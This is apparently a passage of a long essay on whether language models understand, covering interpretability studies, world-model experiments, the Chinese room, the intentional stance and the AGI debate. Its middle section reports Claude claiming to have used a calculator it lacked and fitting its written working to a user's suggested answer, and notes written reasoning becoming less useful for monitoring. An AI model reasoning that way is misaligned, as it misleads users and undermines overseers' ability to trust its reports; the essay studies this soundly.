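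The rhyming experiment tested whether Claude plans a rhyme in advance or looks for one only when it reaches the end of the line. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the earlier word "like", which sets up the comparison. Suppressing them led the model to write a different line ending in "habit".

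In 25 other poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. The model ended the line with the chosen word in 70% of cases, usually after rearranging the sentence to make it fit. For example, it added a verdant meadow to a poem about moonlight. The same change anywhere else in the line had no effect.

The model's computation can therefore depend on a word it won't write until six or seven tokens later, so "it only predicts the next word" is a poor guide to that computation. However, the evidence has gaps. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools missed the plan. And unlike the Texas features, which represent a fact about geography, a planned rhyme represents the model's own future text.

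The study also found features that don't depend on the language of the prompt. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, Claude used largely the same features across all three to represent smallness and oppositeness, along with separate features for the language. When the researchers inserted features for "hot" from an English prompt into the model's processing of the French and Chinese prompts, it produced the opposite of "hot" in the right language. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model only joins sequences of words it has seen. It doesn't refute the octopus argument, since features shared between languages could still lack any connection to things outside language.

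### Good directions from a bad map

The best evidence against coherent world models comes from networks that predict extremely well. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "N NW NE". The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way stretches of street. They trained one network on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third on random walks.

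The networks were excellent by ordinary measures. Nearly every next turn they predicted was legal. The first network found the shortest route between 97% of pairs of places it had never seen together. A probe could read the taxi's current position in more than 90% of cases.

Vafa and colleagues thought that tests that only check whether a model's next move is legal were too easy to pass. In their example, players drop discs into a frame with seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, and any column that isn't full is a legal move. A program that ignores the game and picks columns at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time. Two very different positions can allow exactly the same next moves, and only a long series of moves can reveal the difference.

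Their own tests therefore compare whole continuations. Let $q(s)$ be the taxi's true situation after route $s$, meaning its position and its destination, and let $L_m(s)$ be the set of continuations that the network accepts as possible. For two routes $s_1$ and $s_2$, a coherent map requires that

$$q(s_1)=q(s_2)\;\Rightarrow\; L_m(s_1)=L_m(s_2)$$

How the taxi reached a corner shouldn't affect where it can go next. The network should also accept different continuations when the situations differ. A perfect score on either test is 1.

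| Training routes | Same situation, same continuations | Different situations, different continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The researchers also reconstructed a map from the routes that the random-walk network produced. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan.

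This matters when a route includes detours. The researchers sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with the legal turn to which it had assigned the lowest probability. With 1% of turns replaced, the share of the shortest-route network's routes that were valid fell from 99% to 66%, and with 10% replaced, it fell to 6%. A driver who knows the city can recover from a wrong turn, but this network had learned which turns belong to good routes, and those routes rarely pass through the places where a detour leaves the taxi.

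Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the same networks. Contrary to the earlier conclusion, their paper, *World Modeling in Transformers*, found that the random-walk network has an accurate map. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from its internal states with at least 90% accuracy. They also "teleported" the taxi by replacing the internal pattern for one corner with the pattern for another. In 200 tests, the network chose the right move from the new corner 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they inserted the pattern for a random corner.

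The network's errors came from losing track of its position. It packs the patterns for thousands of corners into a small space, so many of them overlap. Late in a long journey, when the destination was still far away, the signal for the true position became weak and the pattern for another corner could override it. Corners with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns, so most of these errors are harmless, but some lead to an illegal turn. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the correct signal, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the score for treating the same situation consistently rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

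So Vafa and colleagues were wrong to infer from the bad routes of the network trained on random walks that its map was bad, although they were right that it was unreliable. Their conclusion holds up much better for the other two networks. By the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-route network and 17.1% in the one trained with traffic. The shortest-route network had the poorest map of the three, even though it almost always found the shortest route. Random walks reach out-of-the-way intersections from every direction, so training on them does far more to make a network learn how the streets connect.

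### Kepler without Newton

Johannes Kepler could predict planets' positions because he had worked out that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits also makes this advance from prediction to a general law.

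They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means that the predictions account for all the variation in the data. Then they set it a related task, which was to predict the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

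The researchers trained the network further on the correct forces at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits, but it predicted the forces at the other points poorly. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities did well with the same amount of data, so the task was possible. The researchers also trained the network on forces in thousands of other systems and searched for the formula that best fit its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples of systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance.

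Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace much of this failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The tokens for neighbouring bins were unrelated at the start of training, and the network never fully learned which bins were close together, so it could hardly learn a law that depends on distance.

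Liu and colleagues gave their own networks ordinary coordinates and varied how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, probes read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the result was reversed, with about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. The reason is clear from the standard approximation for a moving body's next position:

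$$\vec r_{t+1}\approx 2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}+(\Delta t)^2\,\vec a_t$$

A network given the last two positions needs only the acceleration $\vec a_t$, which is the force divided by the planet's mass, to predict the next position. Two points are too few to fit an ellipse, so the natural approach is to work out the force. A network given 100 points can continue the curve instead, and this gave more accurate predictions over long periods.

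These results change what the orbit study shows. A network that fits ellipses has a coherent model of orbits, even if it isn't Newton's, and its training didn't require it to represent forces. Vafa and colleagues tested for one particular world model, and a network that fails that test may still have another. But Liu and colleagues only probed for forces, so they didn't show that their two-position network could apply gravity to a new problem. A middling probe score is also weak evidence, since they found an $R^2$ of 0.9 for force in a network that apparently worked with ellipses.

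Vafa and colleagues found a similar result when they tested transfer in Othello. They created new tasks by giving each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks on 100 examples at a time. A network that bases its answers on the board should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same board. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703 and an untrained one scored 0.708. The trained networks tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves.

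A network can predict accurately with an incoherent internal model because training rewards it for distinguishing situations only as far as the difference affects its predictions on the training data. If two Othello boards have the same legal moves, confusing them does little or no harm to the network's prediction of the next move, but it leads to errors when the network has to judge which player has more discs.

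In their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues found a hint of the same problem in language models. GPT-4 solved all their puzzles about seating three people in three seats when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave inconsistent answers about which clues could be added, and it scored only 0.21 for consistency. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the result doesn't show how a current reasoning model would do.

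### Asking the model how it did it

Asking a model how it reached an answer would be much easier than tracing millions of features. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. Inside the model, one path estimated that the total was somewhere near 92. Another used the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these gave 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

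When the researchers asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is correct, but the trace showed no sign of it, so Claude had misdescribed its own computation. Lindsey and colleagues point out that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but developed its own way of adding during training without anyone describing that method to it. Claude's explanation of a sum is therefore ordinary fluent output, and it would read the same whatever had happened inside the network.

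Claude's method of addition worked in very different settings, so its mistaken account of that method doesn't show that the addition was a trick. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in a list of scientific references, where Claude had to give the year of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960. Adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995, and when the researchers swapped in a different digit rule, the predicted year changed to match. Claude couldn't report this method, and people can't say much about how they catch a ball either, though they are less likely to offer a detailed and incorrect procedure.

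The steps a model writes before its answer are more promising because they can affect what follows, but they don't always describe the computation that produced the answer. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64 to solve a problem, the researchers' trace of its internal computation matched its written steps. For a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which Claude can't calculate directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It didn't have one, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation.

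In another version of the cosine problem, the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. The written working looked like an independent calculation that confirmed the user's answer. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the supposed cosine changed with it. In the square-root problem, a wrong suggestion did not change the final result.

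These are three hand-picked examples from one model, so they show that written reasoning can misrepresent a computation but not how often it does. The risk should be lower on problems that a model can't solve without writing out steps, because some of the computation then has to happen in those steps. Newer models need to write out less of their computation. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

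### How much researchers can see

The clearest results come from toy worlds such as Othello and Manhattan, where researchers can list every possible state and check the network against it. This matters because a probe can find only what researchers have thought to look for. Nobody has such a list for medicine or office politics. There, researchers can test particular facts and steps, such as Texas in the Dallas question, but not whether the model's representation of the whole subject is consistent.

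The tools for studying large models also miss a lot. Lindsey and colleagues estimated in 2025 that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The method didn't explain why the model attends to particular earlier words, so it couldn't show why Claude had relied on the user's suggested answer. The study's account of how features for familiar names can switch off a refusal is also partial.

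Two leading laboratories have since become less ambitious in their interpretability research. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team announced that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving specific safety problems. Anthropic's team described a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey judges that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but the team also changed course because it needs to investigate misbehaviour in current models now.

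Lindsey is more optimistic about tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools, but doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be its main safeguard. The translations are also fluent text, and could be as plausible and as wrong as Claude's account of carrying the 1. Researchers can check a translation in the same way, by altering the activity it describes and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as the translation implies.

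## What understanding would require

Even a perfect tool for reading a network's internal activity wouldn't settle whether the network understands anything, because people mean different things by "understand". In a 2022 survey of 480 natural-language processing researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could someday understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49% disagreed. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, cite this as a sign of a deeply divided field. (Melanie Mitchell is not the Margaret Mitchell of the stochastic parrots paper.) But the survey didn't specify which sense of "understand" it meant, so some researchers who gave opposite answers may have agreed about the models.

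### Four meanings of "understand"

Someone who asks whether a chatbot understands fevers may mean whether it can reliably answer questions about them, including oddly worded ones and unusual cases. The evidence for this ability is how well the model answers varied questions that it can't have seen. Marcus relies on this sense of "understanding" when he argues from models' mistakes, and Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, rely on it when they argue from models' successes. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes a framework that varies with the chosen questions, answers and explanations. This is sensible, because a chatbot that can advise a parent may be no use to an immunologist.

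They may instead be asking whether the system internally represents how infections, temperature and medicines affect one another, and whether it uses that representation to answer. Researchers can test this by altering the representation and seeing whether the answers change to match. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) defends language models on this basis, while Vafa and colleagues used the bad maps of Manhattan to criticise them.

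Bender and Koller's octopus argument concerns whether the chatbot's word "fever" refers to fevers. The relevant evidence is how the word is connected to the world, such as whether training preserved certain internal states because they carried information about fevers. Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models can have such a connection.

The question may also be about consciousness, or whether making sense of a sentence feels like anything to the system, as getting a joke does to a person. The philosopher John Searle tied understanding to consciousness in his later work. Researchers have no agreed test for consciousness and usually look at behaviour and at similarity to human brains. A chatbot's reports of its own experiences are weak evidence because it learned to write from people who describe theirs.

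In people, feeling that one understands something, knowing about it and being able to refer to it usually go together, but not always. A student can feel sure that he understands a proof and then fail every question about it. Someone who has read only one false sentence about Peano can refer to him while knowing almost nothing about him.

### The Chinese room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. A program with some general information about restaurants could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, even though this isn't stated in the story. Some researchers held that such programs literally understood the stories. Searle called this view "strong AI" and tried to refute it in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980).

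Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing. He also has rules in English for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes and for handing certain symbols back. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he returns answers, but he doesn't know this. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. The argument can be set out as follows:

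1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, then anyone who runs it understands Chinese.
2. Searle runs the program.
3. Searle doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
4. Therefore running the program isn't enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle argues that a program has only syntax, rules about the shapes of symbols, while understanding also needs semantics, the meanings of the symbols. He can follow a rule to write "squoggle squoggle" after "squiggle squiggle" without knowing that the story is about a hamburger.

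Supporters of the systems reply hold that Searle is only one part of what runs the program, and that the whole system, including the rule book and the scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Searle's opponents could say that he now contains two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. He replies that their only reason for believing in the second is that it gives good answers, and whether good answers are enough to show understanding is the question in dispute. He adds that his stomach can also be described as processing information, so by the same reasoning it would understand too.

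The memorisation answer depends on the assumption that if Searle doesn't understand something, nothing inside him does. That isn't generally safe to assume, because people's brains work out distances from small differences between what the two eyes see, even though few people could do the geometry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a related thought experiment by David Cole, in which each of a person's neurons is conscious. The neurons might doubt that together they produced someone who understood English, but they would be wrong.

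Searle's comparison with the stomach has also become weaker. He thought the Chinese symbols carried information only for the people interpreting them. But when researchers edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, the network changed its moves to fit the new position. An arbitrary interpretation of someone's digestion wouldn't predict such a change. Searle could still deny that the network's states mean anything to the network, but its use of them doesn't depend on an observer.

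According to the robot reply, symbols alone aren't enough for understanding, but a computer in a robot with a camera and limbs could understand. Searle imagines himself inside this robot too. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and still only matches shapes. He concludes that a camera just supplies more symbols, whereas Bender and Koller allow that training on more than text might give a system some meaning. But Searle again infers what the robot understands from what the man inside it knows, so anyone who accepts the systems reply will reject this answer as well.

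Critics also ask how Searle knows that other people understand anything, since he has only their behaviour to go on. He answers that his argument is about what understanding is, not how he knows that others have it. The distinction is fair, but it gives people no way to find out whether a particular machine understands.

### What the room implies for a trained network

Searle's argument applies to neural networks too, since a person could in principle do their arithmetic by hand. A model like Llama 3.1 405B performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or about 810 billion in total. At one operation a second, a person would take about 26,000 years to produce one token, and might well learn nothing about the subject of the conversation. But nobody has experience of anything like this process, so intuitions about whether the whole process could understand are weak evidence.

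Searle's argument does not depend on next-token prediction. He also imagines a man operating water pipes that reproduce every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, and he denies that this system understands Chinese. In his view, it copies the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to cause mental states. So if the argument works, it counts against understanding in a perfect brain simulation as much as in a chatbot.

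Searle denies only that running a program is enough by itself for understanding. He thinks machines can understand, because he regards brains as machines, and he leaves open whether other materials could do what brains do. Someone could agree with him and still think a trained network's words are about the world. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, for example, what an internal state represents depends partly on what training selected it for. A network that acquired identical weights by accident would run the same program, but on their account its states wouldn't represent anything, because it would lack that history. Searle would probably reply that training history doesn't supply the causal powers of a brain, but he doesn't identify which of those powers matter.

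In 2010 Searle restated his conclusion in terms of consciousness and intentionality, the property of being about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the 1980 argument doesn't directly support this change. Someone who separates understanding from consciousness could hold that a program can understand without being conscious, or that a robot could be as conscious as a dog without understanding language.

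Consciousness may nevertheless explain why the thought experiment is so persuasive. Readers imagine being the man in the room and notice that they wouldn't be aware of any meaning. This is a reasonable way to think about the man's experience but a poor way to find out whether the whole system has an internal model of restaurants.

Searle's Chinese room argument has no implications for what a system can do, because Searle assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. He has no objection to "weak AI", which treats computers as useful tools for studying the mind. Critics therefore can't use the argument to explain why chatbots hallucinate. A room with a good enough rule book would never invent a court case, and a lawyer could rely on it even if nothing in it understood the law.

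### The intentional stance

The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle thought any theory with this consequence was false. Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, was more sympathetic, because he thought whether something has beliefs depends on how well people can predict its behaviour by treating it as if it had them.

Dennett distinguished three ways of making such predictions. From the physical stance, people apply the laws of physics. From the design stance, they assume that a thing will work as it was built to, so an alarm clock will ring at the time they set. From the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. Someone playing against a chess program can expect it to notice a threat to its queen and try to save it, whereas calculating voltages would not help them.

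Dennett holds that a system really has beliefs if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail. A thermostat barely qualifies, since it has only a few possible states and a description of its design predicts them just as well.

The intentional stance doesn't require taking a chatbot's word for what it believes. If a user mentions that she is six, assuming that the chatbot "believes" this and "wants" to be understood helps predict that it will probably use simple words. The same approach can show that an attribution is wrong. For example, anyone who thought Claude 3.5 Haiku was really calculating a cosine would have expected the same result whatever answer the user suggested, but the result changed.

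Block's machine, which looks up every reply, is a problem for Dennett because the intentional stance would predict its conversation very well. A defender can answer that no such machine could exist, and that any real system with such varied behaviour must have something more interesting inside. Searle's more basic objection is that the difference between a mind and a thermostat must lie in the things themselves, regardless of what an observer finds useful. Dennett could reply that the patterns the stance picks out are real, since anyone who ignores them will make worse predictions.

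Dennett's approach is more useful for judging a language model because it gives different answers for different beliefs, and each answer can turn out to be wrong. It is less helpful for deciding whether the model is conscious, unless one already accepts that good predictions are all there is to having a mind.

### Kinds of understanding inside a network

Mitchell and Krakauer doubt that human understanding is the only kind. They describe human understanding as based on compact models of causes, and give the example of astronomy's progress from Ptolemy's epicycles to Newton's law of gravity. They ask whether language models build anything similar, or whether enormous numbers of statistical correlations could serve the same purpose. If so, they suggest, it might be better to call the result a new form of understanding than a collection of shortcuts. Their 2022 view that models largely lacked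 abilities such as robust generalisation is now out of date, but their question is still a good one.

Beckmann and Queloz try to answer it with evidence from inside networks. They start from the idea that understanding is a matter of grasping connections, and distinguish three kinds:

- Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one internal feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers forced the feature to ten times its usual maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge.
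- State-of-the-world understanding connects facts, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball, and can keep track of changes, as Othello-GPT does.
- Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule that produces them all.

Their main example of principled understanding is a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a circle of 113 numbers, much as we add hours on a clock. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 more than a full circle, so the answer is 13. The transformer soon got all its training examples right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to almost 100%.

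By then the network had stopped relying on a memorised table. It represented each number as an angle and added the angles. In simplified form, its score for a possible answer $c$ to the sum $a+b$ was

$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_{k}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

Each $k$ is a frequency, the number of times the angle goes round as the numbers run from 0 to 113. With $k=1$, the right answer, 13, contributes 1 to the total, but the wrong answer 14 contributes 0.998, which is too close to separate the two. With $k=40$, an arbitrary example, 14 contributes only −0.61, but another wrong answer, 30, contributes 0.994. The network therefore combined five frequencies, and only the right answer contributes close to 1 at all of them.

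Developers had rewarded this network for small weights as well as correct answers, which favoured a compact method over a large table. The case shows that a network can discover a general rule from examples, which one would not expect if it only recombined them. Whether this counts as understanding is more doubtful. A pocket calculator also has a compact mechanism for answering every sum, and few people would say it understands arithmetic. Unlike the calculator, the network found its method by itself, but it can do no more with that method than a calculator can.

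Beckmann and Queloz point out that good mechanisms exist alongside crude shortcuts in the same model. Othello-GPT, for example, seems to rely less on its internal representation of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules of thumb then work well enough. They therefore recommend asking which mechanism handles a given task rather than how much the model as a whole understands.

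### Defining a haiku and writing one

Someone who can explain what a haiku is can probably recognise one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that the same may not be true of language models, so exams designed for people may be invalid tests of models.

Exams can be short because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A person who thinks haikus have lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will give the wrong definition and make the same mistake when writing them. A few questions are therefore enough to expose the error.

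To make this precise, let $\mathcal X$ be all the strings relevant to a concept, such as definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function $f:\mathcal X\to\{0,1\}$ that accepts some of the strings and rejects the rest, and $f^*$ is the correct one. Let $\mathcal F_h$ be the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions $S$ is a "keystone" if it is a smallest set for which

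$$f\in\mathcal F_h\ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all }x\in S\quad\Rightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

A person who gets the keystone questions right must have the concept right, but this doesn't follow for a model, because its interpretation may lie outside $\mathcal F_h$. Mancoridis and colleagues call a model's understanding "potemkin", after the sham villages, if it answers the keystone questions correctly but still has the wrong interpretation. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, then recognised that it didn't rhyme.

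One study tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. A model that defined a concept correctly also had to classify examples, produce new ones under set conditions and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The examples to classify included recent competition poems, games written by economics doctoral students and Reddit posts labelled by behavioural scientists.

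| Model | Classified wrongly | Produced wrongly | Edited wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | about 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | about 28% | 40% | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues report 0.55 for classification because they doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1. The models misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples.

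These results show that a correct definition from one of these models was a poor guide to whether it could use the concept. This is unsurprising, because the models were trained on web text, where definitions of well-known concepts are common. A model can learn to produce these definitions without learning to do anything else with the concepts.

It is less clear that people don't make the same kinds of errors. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they don't report how people did on the same questions. Many students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium but can't find one, which is why economics exams test both. If a correct definition doesn't show that a person understands a concept, then a model that can define a concept but not use it may resemble a weak student.

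To address this concern, Mancoridis and colleagues simulated longer tests, in which models had to define a concept and classify some examples correctly. This helped only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly, and even a model that is usually right will often miss one of the ten.

The formal definition is stricter still, because a single wrong answer means $f\neq f^*$. Someone who miscounts the syllables in one haiku would fail it. Some of the literary tasks may also be harder for models because they process tokens rather than sounds. That would explain a missed rhyme better than a misunderstanding of rhyme would.

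In a separate experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models agreed with their own earlier answers. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, and later had to say which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, but the newer reasoning model o3-mini did so in about 1.5%. So this incoherence isn't a fixed feature of language models.

In another test, models wrote questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them and then graded their own answers. o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o, with unexpected grades in about 33% of cases compared with 23%. Some unexpected grades were grading errors. Claude 3.5, for instance, correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then marked its own answer wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues count this as a misunderstanding, since a judge who understood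 the concept would have accepted the answer. But it may have been a slip, and repeating the question several times would help to show which it was.

All these models are at least a year and a half old, so the rates don't apply to current systems, but the problem of test validity still does. A model that passes an exam for doctors has shown that it can answer questions like those in the exam. A hospital can't assume it also has the other skills that doctors who pass usually have.

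### Does AI already have human-level intelligence?

Chen and colleagues, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, argued in Nature in February 2026 that current language models already have general intelligence, which they informally define as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. According to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, they divide the evidence into three levels: adequate conversation, then olympiad medals and doctoral-level problem solving, and finally revolutionary scientific discoveries. They held that the best models had reached the first two levels, and that the third can't be a requirement because few people reach it. Since then, the mathematician Levent Alpöge has proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude.

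Chen and colleagues' main argument is that, in fairness, AI should be judged the way people judge one another's intelligence, from conversation and problem solving, without looking inside anyone's head. They answer several objections by comparing AI with people. People have false memories, so hallucination doesn't rule out intelligence. A chess master who took ten years to learn the game can be as good as one who took a year, so it doesn't matter that models need far more text than children do.

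In a reply to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that how a system came about is relevant evidence and that using it isn't bias. A shopper can tell at a glance that a piece of fruit was grown, but should look more closely after learning that many people are making convincing fakes. Maudlin is right, so a model needs to pass more varied tests than a person would, but it doesn't follow that no test could ever be enough.

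Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus also replied in Nature and published a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In one study they cite, people and models often agreed about how reliable news sources were. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models still gave confident verdicts. This is a better objection than a single wrong answer because it identifies when people and models diverge.

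Other parts of their reply are outdated. They wrote that models struggle with long chains of reasoning, but models now work on engineering projects for days. They also wrote that AI proofs of open problems mostly recombined existing techniques and that the problems were sometimes merely obscure, but the Riemann hypothesis isn't obscure.

Chen and colleagues have a good case if intelligence means broad ability, although Epoch AI found that no model met its standard for an employee, which is evidence that this ability does not extend to "almost all" cognitive tasks. Their case is weaker on world models. They hold that a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. The network trained on Manhattan's shortest routes answered ordinary questions almost perfectly and went wrong only after detours, so a test of that predictive ability has to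 include the kinds of changes that expose such errors.

In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces their claim to functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do and not by what they are made of. But functionalists care about the causes inside a system as well as its output, so they can reject Block's look-up machine, unlike someone who judges by behaviour alone. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects less to the argument than to the question. That is reasonable, since people could agree that a model is "generally intelligent" and still not know whether to trust it with a particular job.

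### Comparisons with deafblind people

Critics often argue that a model can't have concepts of things it has never seen or touched. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, Agüera y Arcas (2022) disagrees, arguing that statistics amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense". An earlier version of the essay used the writings of Helen Keller, who was deafblind, and Daniel Kish, who is blind, to argue that people don't need any particular sense to form concepts, so models might form them too.

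Bender (2024), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of ‘AI’*, argues that he can't show that models are like people, with relationships and inner lives, and that he instead dehumanises blind and deafblind people by likening them to something that isn't human because of their disability. Bender (2026) repeated the objection in a February lecture and cited the Nature article as a recent case of the same argument. The closest parallel in the article is its example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Chen and colleagues use him to argue that intelligence doesn't require physical movement.

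Bender's moral objection is separate from whether the comparison with Keller works as an argument. It works against the claim that nobody can have a concept of colour without sight, but it doesn't show that a system with no senses at all can have one. Keller had touch, taste and smell, and she learned the word "water" when her teacher spelled it into one of her hands while water ran over the other. Her case fits Bender and Koller's view that people learn language by interacting with others about things they both attend to.

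The Hawking example is less open to the moral objection, because it depends on everyone agreeing that Hawking was brilliant. But it has a similar gap. Hawking had a body and spent his early life moving around in the world, so his case can't show what someone who had never done so would understand.

### A theorem and an invented citation

Evidence about one ability does not establish whether a system has another. If a system proved a new theorem and then cited a paper that doesn't exist, it would be a mistake to conclude from the citation that it never understood the mathematics, or from the theorem that it must understand what it writes.

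The proof is strong evidence of mathematical ability, especially if the system found it without much help. To test how flexible that ability is, a mathematician could remove one of the theorem's assumptions and ask which step now fails. The citation shows that the system can't reliably recall references or recognise when it should abstain. Mathematicians also misremember references, but they can usually tell a paper they have read from one that sounds plausible. If a proof checker was involved, it would have rejected any false step, whereas nothing checked the citation.

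Beckmann and Queloz's account makes the combination unsurprising, since one model can use a general method for the proof and a simple association for the reference. A familiar author's name may have been enough to suppress the system's usual tendency to decline. The result alone doesn't show how the system produced the proof or the reference. To find out, researchers would have to alter its representation of, say, a mathematical group and see whether its later steps changed as group theory requires.

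The octopus argument is weakest when applied to the theorem. Nobody has ever seen or touched a prime number, and much of what "prime" means lies in its relations to other mathematical terms, which a system can learn from text alone. A citation, however, has to match an actual paper, and a well-formed citation doesn't guarantee that one exists. But the fake reference doesn't prove that the system's words refer to nothing. If it names a real mathematician as the author, it may well refer to her and say something false about her, as Luke did with Peano.

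Neither the difficult mathematics nor the made-up citation reveals much about whether the system is conscious. People who thought it was unconscious already believed that unconscious machines could do such mathematics or could soon learn to, so they have no new reason to change their minds. The citation needn't trouble people who thought it was conscious, since conscious people make things up too.

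A journal editor doesn't need to settle any of this. She could accept the theorem once experts had confirmed the proof, and send the bibliography back for correction.
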